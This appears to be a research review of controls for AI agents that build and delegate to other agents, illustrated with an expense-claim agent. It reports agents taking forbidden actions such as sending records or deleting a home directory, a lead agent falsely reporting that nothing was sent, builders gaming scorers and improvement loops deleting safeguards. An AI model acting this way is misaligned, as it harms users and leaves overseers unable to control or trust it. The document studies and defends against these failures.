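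The scorer should run under an account that the builder can't write to. This separation kept the cheating attempts in the Meta-Agent Challenge from succeeding. But the perfect score of 2.0 in the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that even a scorer the agent can't modify can fail if it relies on evidence the agent supplies. For the expense agent, the scorer should read the payment system's log of what it paid, not the agent's summary of what it decided.

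Protecting only the scorer leaves the builder able to change other parts of the loop. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation, so a locked scorer would have covered many of them. In ADAS, the largest group, 42%, concerned how the harness ran the agent, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, 30% concerned records. A company would do better to also keep the builder from changing the program that starts the test run, the stored results, and the rule that decides which version wins.

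None of this helps with a case nobody has thought of. Graziano's teams collect complaints and records from live use, have experts decide which ones are real failures, and add those to the golden dataset. The builder needs to see such a case to fix the fault, and after that it can't serve as a hidden test. If the £45 taxi fare gets through, the finance team should give that claim to the builder and write a different one, perhaps a €60 dinner, for the set the builder never sees.

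## Do an organisation's rules still bind the agent at the end of the chain?

A finance team can use a set of hidden claims to test whether its expense agent follows the $50 rule today. Whether the rule still holds when the agent hands part of its work to helpers depends on how the company sends rules down the policy chain. The company can send them as instructions that each agent passes to the next, such as "ask a manager about any claim of $50 or more". It can also use permissions, which a system outside the agents enforces. For example, a payment tool can reject any claim of $50 or more unless a manager has approved it.

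An agent's instructions and its permissions often don't match. In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised. Nothing outside the model confined the sub-agent to the project directory.

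### Rules passed on in words

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, MasDrift, to measure how often agents overstep a user's limits when they divide up ordinary work. It has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task asks for some preparation and forbids certain actions until the user approves them. In one finance task, the agents check a week's vendor payments and draft a batch for approval, but they must not issue a payment, email a vendor, change a payment's status or post to the ledger. The agents have tools for both the permitted and the forbidden actions. Nobody attacks the agents or plants instructions, so the only pressure to overstep comes from trying to finish the task.

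The researchers ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of two, four or eight peers that hand work to one another, and with trees in which supervisors divide the work among two, four or eight workers. They also tested versions of the four-peer network and the four-worker tree with specialised roles, for nine arrangements in total. Five of the six model setups used the same model for every agent. In the sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol led and the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano did the rest.

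A program recorded an unauthorised action whenever a reserved tool call took effect. A language model then read the messages between agents and judged whether, and at which handoff, the user's limit had weakened or disappeared before an agent acted. On 132 cases labelled by people, the model was right 91% of the time, but it missed one in six of the cases where the limit had weakened or disappeared.

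Averaged over the five single-model setups, the results were:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Four peers | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Four specialised peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One-level tree, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two-level tree, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
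| Two-level tree, four specialised workers | 97.9% | 12.6% |
| Three-level tree, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The trees finished more tasks but broke far more limits. The number of agents doesn't explain the extra violations, because eight peers almost never overstepped. But the three-level trees also made about 69 tool calls per task, compared with about ten for the eight peers, so they had many more chances to break a limit. Xu and colleagues also told workers in the trees to complete their part "end-to-end" and use every relevant tool, but gave the peers no such instruction. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompts rather than the hierarchy.

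The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are less precise than the others. Xu and colleagues describe 600 tasks for every setup, but their token totals for Sol match only 200. With 200 tasks, one percentage point in Sol's results is two tasks.

In one run, a clinic's user asked for a child's immunisation record to be prepared for a nurse to review before anything went to the school. The lead agent repeated this limit correctly, but the supervisor below it passed an empty message to its two workers. Both worked out the task from the information they had and sent the record to the school. In the other half of the tree, where the limit had arrived, the agents stopped after preparing a draft and asked the user. The lead agent then incorrectly reported that nobody had sent anything.

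An agent can also receive a limit intact and still break it. In the three-level trees that ran on Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. Even allowing for the judge's mistakes, most of these agents broke a rule they had received, so better handoffs wouldn't have helped much.

By contrast, Sol's teams lost the limit in 45% of runs but took a reserved action in only 0.6%, because the agents at the end of the chain usually held back anyway. When Sol led a tree of Nano agents, the limit went missing about as often as in Sol's own trees, but unauthorised actions rose from 1.0% to 24.9% of tasks. The rate in Nano's own trees was 9.4%, so the mixed team was worse than either model alone. Companies have a good reason to build mixed teams, since a strong lead with cheap workers costs less, but they would miss this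 danger if they tested only Sol.

### Why losses don't simply multiply

Suppose each handoff keeps a rule with probability 0.95. If five handoffs are independent of one another, the rule survives all of them with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so nearly a quarter of such chains would lose it.

Real losses aren't independent. If each of three handoffs carried the same 5% risk of losing a limit, 35% of the losses would happen at the first. In MasDrift's three-level trees, where work passes through at least three handoffs, 72% of the losses happened there. The lead agent restates the user's request for all the other agents, so anything it leaves out is missing from every branch below, and later agents can't easily restore a limit they never saw. Agents that run on the same model may also tend to drop the same kinds of phrase.

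Across all arrangements with several agents, 88% of losses came at the first handoff. But three quarters of the losses were in teams that Sol led, so this figure mostly reflects one model's teams. In DeepSeek V4 Flash's teams, 53% of losses came at the first handoff and 45% at the second.

The figure of 0.77 can therefore be too low or too high. If a rule that survives the first handoff nearly always survives the rest, a chain of five keeps it about 95% of the time. With Sol in the lead, the same chain could hardly keep it more than 55% of the time. If a company has little time for checking, the best place to check is the first restatement of the rule, which is usually the builder's specification when one agent builds another.

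### Narrowing permissions at each handoff

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of enforcing the limits from outside the agents. Before each run, a separate model turned the user's request into a policy with one rule for each tool. The rule set out what the agents could use the tool on, and whether they could use it now, only after approval, or never. A monitor then checked every tool call and gave it two scores. The scope score ρ is 0 if the call fits the rule, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The stage score ζ is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never". The verdict depends on

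max(ρ, ζ),

where 0 allows the call, 1 asks the user and 2 blocks it. A vendor payment from the drafted batch has the right scope but needs approval, so the monitor asks.

In the "source" version, the monitor always used the policy from the original request. In the "chain" version, each handoff carried its own copy of the policy, which could be narrowed but never widened. Ordinary code enforced this by copying every existing limit and discarding any proposal to loosen one. But a model chose which limits to add, and it was given only the inherited policy, the subtask, the receiving agent's role and the list of tools, not the user's request.

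| Models | Tasks with an unauthorised action: no checks | Chain | Source | Needed calls blocked: chain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 16.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 54.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.7% | 0.4% |
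| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 51.7% | 3.5% |

The chain version almost eliminated unauthorised actions, but it also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The mixed team's completion rate fell by 36 percentage points. An agent that delegates can't foresee everything the next one will need. If the expense agent lets a helper read only receipts, the helper can't look up the exchange rate for a dinner in Zurich. The code prevented widening as intended, but it gave the model no warning when it had narrowed the policy too far.

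Checking against the original request lowered completion by only 1.6 points on average. It looks weaker on unauthorised actions, mainly because the test was set up to answer yes whenever the monitor asked the user for permission. When Xu and colleagues replayed the runs with every answer changed to no, unauthorised actions occurred in at most 0.1% of tasks. Results with real users would fall between the two, and would be closer to the automatic-yes results for users who click through permission prompts.

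These were simulated office tasks in English, with one run for each combination of task, arrangement, model and defence. None of the agents wrote or deployed another agent.

### The conditions of attenuation

Attenuation, the limit on how much authority a delegation may pass on, has a precise form. Suppose a parent agent *p* starts a child *c*. Let *A* be the set of actions an agent may take, *S* the set of things it may take them on, *b* its budget and *e* the time its permissions expire. The delegation is valid if

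*A*_c ⊆ *A*_p, *S*_c ⊆ *S*_p, *b*_c ≤ *r*_p and *e*_c ≤ *e*_p.

Here *r*_p is what remains of the parent's budget after its own spending and what it has set aside for other children. An expense agent that may read and pay travel claims until December could start a helper that reads the Berlin office's claims until Friday. It couldn't let the helper pay suppliers' invoices, because it doesn't have that permission itself.

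The budget condition fails if a system checks each child separately. A parent with $500 left can give two children $200 each, but the remaining $100 is too little to give a third the same amount. A system that only compares each $200 request with the original $500 would approve the third child and every one after it. The system also has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous $200 requests when only $300 is left.

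*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon researchers that builds these conditions into the software that runs the agents. When an agent tries to start a child agent, the system looks up the parent's permissions in its own ledger and refuses any request that exceeds them. It also refuses to lend a child a larger budget than the parent has left. L3M counts budgets in model calls, and a child's loan returns to the parent when the child retires. A system that counted budgets in money could return only the unspent part.

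L3M is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. The proofs show, for example, that the check on a new child never lets through permissions the parent lacks, and that no agent can grant permissions to itself. Proof was useful because the obvious rule for a whole tree of agents, that a child's permissions always lie within those recorded for the agent at the top, turned out to be false. Each child also gets access to its parent's own branches of the code, which the record doesn't list. The rule had to include these branches before it could be proved.

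The proof for the whole tree stops applying where a person later changes an agent's permissions, and the budget proof covers only a single batch of loans. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks add up to a secure system but haven't proved it. Their argument doesn't cover an agent with an unrestricted terminal, and an agent it does cover can still make a bad decision with permissions it properly holds.

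### Signed chains, revocation and orphaned sub-agents

L3M can look up parents and children in its ledger. An agent that calls tools run by other systems can instead carry proof of its authority. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) proposes doing this with tokens. Before using a tool, an agent requests permission from a policy engine, which applies fixed rules and issues a token if they allow the request. The token names the agent, the action, the resource and the purpose, and sets an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. A digital signature makes any later change detectable. In the example policy for a bank, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

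A supervisor agent can sign a further token for a worker. The action and resource stay the same, the budget and lifetime can't increase, and the number of further handoffs allowed must fall each time. When the worker calls the tool, a gateway follows the chain back to the policy engine's signature. At every step, it checks the signature, compares the grant with the one above it, and looks for revoked tokens. This takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three levels. A worker can't gain authority from a persuasive message, but the policy itself can still be wrong even when the signatures are valid.

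AgentCap's published budget condition compares each child's budget with its parent's but doesn't add up the budgets of siblings. A parent with five calls left could therefore give three children two calls each, six in total, and meet the condition each time, unless the software also keeps a shared count.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap mainly against planted instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% on the older GPT-4o. Across AgentDojo and a second benchmark, success on ordinary tasks fell by 3 to 12 percentage points. There is much less evidence on delegation. In small controlled scenarios, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to exceed delegated authority or reuse it in another session. This confirms that the code works as designed in those cases, but it is little evidence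 of how AgentCap would handle an attacker who looks for new ways around it.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires, though it can't reverse a payment already made. If a company discovers that outside text has hijacked a supervisor agent, it can revoke the supervisor's token, and the next call by any worker below it will fail too. AgentCap can also revoke permissions automatically. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every suspicious event, to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. On the default settings, the agent loses permission to change anything after the second event, and all its permissions after the third.

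A sub-agent becomes an orphan if it carries on after its parent has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommended that stopping an agent should also stop its sub-agents. When L3M retires an agent, it also retires every agent below it, starting with the lowest level. It deletes their permissions but keeps the record of what they did. L3M can also restrict a parent to sub-agents that end as soon as the call that started them returns. In AgentCap, an orphan might keep running, but if its token lasted 30 seconds, it would soon be unable to send money.

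Credentials can also remain valid when the agent that passed them on is no longer trustworthy. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the permissions an agent has received, *D*, from those it may use at the moment, *E*(*t*), and require that

*E*(*t*) ⊆ *D*.

Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B to C, which is allowed to read and write a file. If a monitor reports a problem with A, the system could stop C from writing while still letting it read, without changing C's credentials. It would also stop C from writing if A's status were missing or out of date. If C has read something suspicious, the system restricts that branch of the work, including what B does there, but not other branches.

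Agent-ZTA is only a proposal, which Khan and Syed support with worked examples but no measurements. It depends on a separate monitor to detect the problem, and its cautious default means that payments could stop whenever the monitor does.

### A built agent is not its builder's delegate

All these designs compare a child agent with its parent. A built agent often has no parent in this sense, as the expense agent shows. An employee asks a builder for the agent. The builder's account can edit code and deploy it to the finance department's project, but it can't pay claims. When the builder deploys the agent, the cloud runs it under a service account, either one set aside for it or the project's default. If an administrator has let that account read every employee's claims and release payments, the new agent has permissions that the builder never had and so couldn't have delegated.

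Delegation requires that a child agent have no permissions its parent lacks. The expense agent breaks this rule, as it should, because it can make payments and the builder has no need to. But without the builder's permissions as a limit, the new agent's permissions go unchecked unless the deployment system checks them. If the default account can also read payroll records, the expense agent can too, and the builder would still pass every check.

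For a built agent, a better condition is

*G*_built ⊆ *G*_approved,

where *G*_approved is a list from the person responsible for the money or data. For the expense agent, the list might allow it to read travel claims and pay those under $50, and the deployment system would refuse any account that can do more. MasDrift offers some indirect support, since checking against the user's original request worked better than relying on what agents had passed along.

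Each design leaves a gap between the builder and the agent it builds. In L3M, the expense agent could be the builder's child, but then it couldn't pay claims unless the builder could, and it would stop when the builder was retired. If a person gives it permissions directly, it can pay claims and keep running, but L3M's proof no longer connects it to the builder. In AgentCap, the expense agent would get its tokens directly from the policy engine, so revoking the builder's tokens wouldn't affect it. In Agent-ZTA, the builder wouldn't be on the expense agent's delegation path. If the company found that someone had tampered with the builder, the agents the builder had already made would keep running as before.

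The same is true when people leave. If the employee resigns on Friday and the company closes the account, the builder can no longer use it, but the expense agent still pays claims on Monday because it has its own identity. The company probably wants the payments to continue, but someone has to know that no one is looking after the agent now.

Budgets have the same problem. If a company builds 25 agents and lets each spend $5,000 a month, together they can spend $125,000, even if the department's limit is $50,000. Each agent starts its own chain, so a check within each chain won't detect the overspending. The department needs one shared count of all the agents' spending, kept at the point where payments go out.

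Written rules don't carry over automatically. A company may give its builder agent a file of 20 rules, such as never sending customer data abroad, but the built agent gets only the rules that the builder passes on. If the builder passes on each rule with probability 0.95, and omissions are independent, all 20 reach the built agent only about 36% of the time. The built agent may then work without a missing rule for a year, whereas a sub-agent usually ends with its task.

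L3M could help by letting a group of agents share a "persona", a set of files with instructions that only a person can publish. Each new agent starts from the current version, so it gets the company's rules from the company rather than from its builder's memory of them. This makes the rules more likely to reach each new agent but doesn't enforce them, because each agent can edit its own copy.

L3M also supports a division of work that suits building agents better than a parent-child arrangement does. One agent can write and compile a program but can't run it, and a second can run the program but can't change it. Whoever supervises them passes the exact version to the second agent, identified by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A hijacked builder could still write bad code, but it couldn't deploy it on its own. Compiling can itself run code, so the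 builder needs a sandbox as well. Eisenach and colleagues offer this as a pattern companies can use, but L3M doesn't require it.

### Identities, owners and registries

If the deployment system is the only place where a built agent can be linked to its builder, it should record that link. The simplest step is to give every built agent a separate identity. When 25 agents share a default service account, the payment log can't show which of them paid a claim, and closing the account to stop one agent stops all 25. A separate identity solves both problems, but it doesn't limit what the agent may do, so an agent with too many permissions is still just as dangerous.

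Sharma and Shah (2026) point out in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that a log can record every call without showing which delegation a call belonged to. Their untested draft architecture attaches an identifier for each delegation and its parent to the work itself. A company could extend Agent-ZTA's idea to the building of agents by keeping a provenance record that links each built agent to its builder. If a builder turned out to be compromised, the company could let all of that builder's agents keep reading claims but stop them from making payments until somebody had checked the agents.

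An agent needs a named owner as well as an identifier, because someone has to decide whether the agent is still needed. Reid and colleagues recommended an owner for each agent. For the expense agent, this should be someone in finance who can change the limit or switch the agent off, not simply the employee who typed the prompt. The registry should record the owner's role as well as their name, so that responsibility passes to a successor. A person who owns 25 agents may not know what most of them do, and this wouldn't be visible in a registry that lists an owner for every agent.

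A registry, or central list of agents, is useful only if the agents are in it. In L3M, the list is complete almost by definition, because an agent exists only as a name in the ledger. But an agent with an unrestricted terminal could start another program outside L3M that the ledger wouldn't include. Google's registry automatically adds agents that run on its managed service, but not those on an employee's laptop or another company's cloud. Khan and Syed assume that reliable records of identity and delegation exist. None of this work measures what share of a real company's agents a registry contains, so the evidence that registries are complete is weak.

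A company can roughly estimate what share of its agents are in its registry by comparing the registry with another source, such as the bills from its model providers. If the bills lead to 50 agents and 30 of them are in the registry, that suggests a share of about 60%. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that someone set up properly is more likely to be on both lists, while one that runs on a free model on someone's laptop may be on neither.

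Having important tools refuse any caller that isn't in the registry is more effective than searching for missing agents, which will always leave some out. If the payment tool accepts only registered identities with an owner and an approved list of permissions, an unregistered expense agent can't pay anyone, so its owner has a reason to register it. The registry may still be incomplete, but it would cover the agents that can spend money. This fails if an agent uses an employee's account, because the payment tool treats the agent as an authorised employee. The tool therefore also needs to reject automated payments from employees' ordinary accounts.

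## Which controls can be built into the pipeline, and do they work?

A payment tool can reject unregistered callers in a fraction of a second, at any hour, whether there is one agent or 25. Human reviewers can't keep up as agents multiply, so companies have good reason to build more controls into the pipeline. These controls range from checks that an engineer writes after a failure to teams of agents designed to withstand an attack. Researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

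### Turning failures into lasting rules

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who tried to work almost entirely without code review. For 12 weeks the engineer, a professor of software engineering and co-author of the paper, used Anthropic's Claude to build a service that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. US public universities had a legal deadline to make these materials accessible. Claude wrote 420,000 lines of production code, and the professor read almost none of it.

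He studied the failures instead. When an agent made a mistake, he decided whether it was a one-off or would recur because nothing in the project prevented it. If it was likely to recur, he either changed the design to make it impossible or added an automatic check. Of the 88 incidents in his notes, 35 concerned checks and 20 concerned design changes.

Agents repeatedly ignored the boundaries between parts of the program. At first, he had other agents audit the code for violations. As the project grew, the code no longer fit into an auditor's context, and the audits became expensive and inconsistent. He then wrote a catalogue of the components and their boundaries, and gradually replaced the auditing agents with ordinary programs that apply the catalogue the same way every time. Agents also kept breaking project rules that nobody had told them about, so he added a step that looks up the rules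 for the files an agent is about to change and puts them in its instructions.

A company could treat the expense agent's errors the same way. If a builder writes the wrong rule for a claim of exactly $50, someone could correct that line, or could add a pipeline check that gives every agent with a spending limit a test claim for exactly that amount. The check would also test the next 24 agents for the same mistake.

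Controls on this scale took 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools, 2.75 times as many as the product itself. The whole project cost about $60,000, of which $50,000 was the salary of the professor who decided which failures mattered and only $2,000 was for Claude subscriptions. Davis and colleagues report that the long sessions caused the professor physical strain and hurt his personal relationships, so few people could or should keep up this pace.

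This is a single case, with no comparison project and no independent count of defects. The engineer had 16 years of experience and the authority to change anything. Davis and colleagues expect that people without that authority in a larger company would only patch individual faults. The method also depends on visible failures, because he accepted any work that raised no alarm. Some users received documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost part of their meaning. When he applied the lessons to two later projects, the early work went faster, but new kinds of failure still appeared.

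### Rules on sequences of actions

Checks on code can miss problems that arise only from the order of a running agent's actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step is harmless by itself, and the agent may have permission for both, but together they could leak confidential data. An ordinary list of permissions can't prevent this, because it covers each action separately.

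They define a policy *j* as a function

π_j(*A*, *P_i*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

*A* is the agent with its registered details, *P_i* is the path of steps it has taken, and *s*\* is the action it proposes next. Σ holds facts shared across all the company's agents, such as which agents have read which data. The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. An ordinary permission is a special case that uses only *A* and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. An instruction in a prompt isn't a policy in this sense because it can't stop an action.

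For the email example, the company gives its data sensitivity levels. The score for an external email is the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. An agent that has read nothing sensitive scores 0, and one that has read level 3 data on a scale up to 5 scores 0.6. A policy engine outside the agent then combines the scores from all policies,

*v_i* = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j),

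and lets the action pass, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it. The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if the policies are independent. It also grows with the number of policies. If 20 of them each score 0.05, *v_i* is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, so the engine might block an action that every single policy rates as low risk. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that new policies only log their verdicts at first.

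Kaptein and colleagues argue for this design but don't test it. They say they present no implementation or experiments, yet they also describe a working product from Kyvvu, a company all three authors are affiliated with. The product checks actions before they happen, but its scores are severity ratings, not probabilities measured against real violations. They give no figures for how many violations it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. The design also assumes that the agent can't bypass the engine, but an agent that can run code might send the email from its own script.

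*ActPlane* (2026) addresses this weakness by enforcing rules in the operating system, which also handles the actions of an agent's scripts. Its benchmark deliberately includes violations that go through a second program or build up over several events. A coding agent must first translate each written rule into machine-readable form, and translation errors count against the system. ActPlane outperformed rival systems mainly on the runs that broke a rule, but its developers also wrote the benchmark. A fair test needs harmless runs as well, since a system that blocks everything would stop every violation. *VIGIL* (2026), which compares another enforcement system with three alternatives, counts any violation reported on a harmless run as a false alarm.

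A rule on sequences could also catch an employee who splits one large expense into several small claims. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study, uses the example of a daily spending cap for each recipient. The system keeps a counter for recipient *k* on day *w* and allows a payment *v* only if

spent_{*k,w*} + *v* ≤ *c*.

With a daily cap *c* of $49.99, if an employee split a $160 dinner into four $40 claims, the first would be paid automatically and the company could send the other three to a manager. The counter has to use completed payments and a clock that the agent can't change. An employee could still spread the claims over four days. Honest employees would also wait more often, because someone with a $30 taxi fare and a $25 lunch on the same day would now need a signature.

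Checking each payment separately is simpler, but even that isn't always possible from outside the agent. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, an engineering head at the software company meshIQ, points out that some agent frameworks have no reliable place to intercept an action. A company using such a framework would need to put the check in the payment tool.

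### Designing agents against a simulated attacker

All these checks constrain an agent that someone has already designed. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, make safety part of the automated design. One model designs a team of agents, choosing their roles, their tools and which of them can communicate. A second model plays an attacker that takes over one agent in the team by rewriting its instructions. The designer sees the most damaging attacks and revises the team, and the cycle repeats. Formally, it looks for the design *a* that maximises

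E[*q*(*a*) + η*s*(*a*′)],

where *q* is the quality of the team's work when nobody attacks it, *a*′ is the same team after the worst attack, *s* is its safety in that state, and η is the weight on safety.

Nöther and colleagues tested the method in six simulated settings, with language models scoring quality and safety from 1 to 5. In the four settings with detailed safety figures, the starting teams, which already had two common safeguards, scored at least 4.3 for safety without an attacker but 1.5 to 3.2 with one. The redesigned teams scored 3.8 to 4.6 under attack, and the quality of their normal work stayed about the same or improved. In a separate test that replaced the safety judge with fixed rules, attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time against the redesigned teams, compared with 9% to 56% against the original safeguards.

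Many of the new designs added agents that review or watch the others. Often, one agent had to request an action, another draft it and a third approve it, which is close to separation of duties. But every extra agent makes the team more expensive to run, and the search itself is expensive because it tests each design both with and without the attacker.

Preparing for a stronger attacker didn't reliably help. When the designer had to plan for three hijacked agents instead of one, the quality of the office assistant's work fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Safety rose slightly in two settings and fell in the other two. MaMa also depends on a trustworthy designer, so it doesn't protect against a builder that weakens the safeguards.

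### Does more governance improve behaviour?

The reviewing agents in these teams are also language models, and they help only if they follow their instructions. Longer instructions can make an agent perform worse. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) put a procedure of about 5,200 characters before each task. The procedure tells the agent how to work through the task and which kinds of decision it must not make alone.

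They used a benchmark of 75 simulated healthcare administration tasks. In a third of them, the agent asks an insurer to authorise a treatment. In another third, it decides such requests for the insurer ("utilisation management"), and in the rest it coordinates a patient's care. A grader checks the records that the agent leaves behind. Each model did the same tasks with and without the procedure:

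| Model | Task | Solved without procedure | Solved with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Authorisation requests | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 8% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Authorisation requests | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Authorisation requests | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Authorisation requests | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Care coordination | 25% | 8% |

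Each figure comes from 24 or 25 tasks with one attempt at each, so one task is worth about four percentage points. The best evidence that the procedure helps is that Gemini and Kimi each solved five more authorisation tasks with it and failed none that they had solved without it. But Gemini did much worse at utilisation management with the procedure, and its score fell by 0.25 on a partial-credit scale from 0 to 1.

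On a smaller model, Qwen3.6 35B, the procedure reduced the number of solved tasks from two out of 20 to one. Telling the agent in one sentence to re-read every record it had written raised the number to four. Johnson and Naimi suspect that a weak model has no capacity to spare for a long procedure while it works on the task. That could be right, but the gain of two tasks could easily be luck, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, didn't benefit from the procedure either.

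Specific instructions worked better than general ones for authorisation requests. Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what a complete answer needed in each case, based on the case's own policy and published standards. The model then solved 68% of the tasks, or 48% when they removed the case-specific facts. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers had refined the descriptions after seeing failures on the same 25 tasks. For care coordination, the general procedure scored higher.

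The wording of the procedure also mattered. It told agents to bring each case to its final status, and one model kept submitting requests it should have held back. Giving the model permission to override the recommendation to submit made no difference. It solved one of the hardest tasks only after the researchers listed refusing, asking for more information and escalating as equally valid ways to finish. The expense agent's instructions should therefore define sending a claim to a manager as completing the job, and its tests should give full credit for doing so.

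The study provides little evidence about firmer controls. It measured how well agents did their tasks, not how often they exceeded their authority, and Johnson and Naimi didn't test enforced policies or human approval. A payment tool can reject an unapproved $400 claim even if the model has no spare capacity.

### How an automatic gate can lose a safeguard

A builder that keeps trying to improve an agent may remove safeguards that make the agent slower or less successful. The usual gate accepts a change if the test score rises, so it may reward the builder for deleting such a safeguard. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied this in 411 improvement loops. The agents had four written safeguards against a particular harm, such as using another person's login. In most loops, a program proposed deleting one safeguard per round, and a gate accepted or rejected the deletion.

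Overlapping safeguards hide the damage. If two rules each prevent the harm, deleting one changes almost nothing that a test can measure. A typical batch of 40 tasks contained only about four risky ones. Even if a deletion raised the rate of harm to 5%, the most the researchers counted as safe, four risky tasks would reveal it with a probability of only

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19.

In one loop, the gate checked every risky task in its batch and still accepted three deletions. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs, which looked acceptable, but the rate was 57.5% when a weaker model used the same instructions. A company could cause the same increase by moving an approved agent to a cheaper model.

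A stricter gate helps when safeguards barely lower the agent's performance. On the login tasks, a gate that accepted any higher score left five of six agents unprotected, while one that required a statistically significant gain left none unprotected. But some safeguards lower performance noticeably. In a simulated clean-up job with a tight step limit, removing all four safeguards raised one model's success rate from 30% to 100%. In this job, the stricter gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete the rule that the agent must ask the owner first.

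Larger tests can make this worse. In one setting, all six agents stayed protected when the gate used 20 tasks per round, but none did when it used 40. The larger test detected the small gain from a deletion more reliably, so the gate was more likely to approve it.

Two remedies preserved the overlap between safeguards. The gate can restore the original safety text after every change, or it can remove each remaining safeguard in turn and check that the agent stays safe without it. The second remedy took 30 extra test runs per safeguard. Restoring the text isn't always enough, because changes elsewhere in the instructions can also make the agent less safe. A standard optimiser kept every safety rule word for word, but two of its three final agents still misused logins when run on a weaker model. The results don't indicate how often a real builder would propose deleting a safeguard, because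 So and colleagues forced most of the deletions.

### Safeguards beyond the builder's reach

Safeguards, like scorers, should be kept where the builder can't edit them. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping graders, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, and banning self-edits that widen the agent's access. They also cite research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turned off security checks in later work. The files where a builder saves its lessons therefore need protection too.

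*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with several built-in controls. The system never loads the scoring programs, hidden tests or passwords into the agent's environment. If a change to the agent produces a suspiciously large gain, the system holds it back until someone has reviewed it. The agent can propose new ways to evaluate its work, but these normally take effect only after a person approves them. Even so, two checking programs written by the system's operator had flaws that an agent could exploit for a full round before anyone fixed them.

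It is hard to keep safeguards out of the builder's reach when a company asks the builder to set them up, as in Google's expense agent labs. With a few prompts, an employee can have a builder set up both an agent and all the safeguards meant to control it.

A company can let a builder propose a safeguard but not activate it. Banning builders from writing safeguards would be wasteful, because a builder can write a payment check in minutes and the finance employee who needs it may not know how. Once the builder proposes a rule, someone in finance confirms that it matches the policy, and a release account that the builder can't use installs it. After that, the builder can at most read the rule. This takes one human decision per rule rather than one per claim. Engineers also have to set up the release account and the protected storage, but all 25 agents can share them.

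The person who approves a safeguard needs evidence that it works. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) suggests pairing every safety check with deliberately broken versions of the system. If the check passes any of them, it is faulty. For the expense agent, one broken version could have a limit of $60, another could pay claims of exactly $50, and a third could skip the manager. The test is easy to run, but it only covers mistakes that somebody has thought of.

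### A gate sequence for the expense agent

These controls form the following sequence for the version of the agent that pays claims under $50. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Stage | Automatic checks | What requires a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaffolding | The specification names an owner and links every limit to the travel policy. Finance's hidden test claims are in storage the builder can't open. | Finance settles what happens at exactly $50 and what "out of the norm" means. The owners of the money and data approve a list of permissions. |
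| Before deployment | The agent passes the hidden claims and has no permissions beyond the list. The payment tool refuses an unapproved $400 claim. The gate fails every broken version. | The owner approves the first release and any new safeguard. |
| After every later change | The pipeline repeats the deployment checks, restores the safety text and tests the agent with each written safeguard removed in turn. | The change affects a limit, permission, tool, safeguard or model, produces an unusually large gain, or breaks a claim the agent used to get right. |
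| During each payment | The payment tool checks the amount, the employee's total for the day and any required approval. | The claim or the day's total reaches $50, or the agent flags the claim as unusual. |

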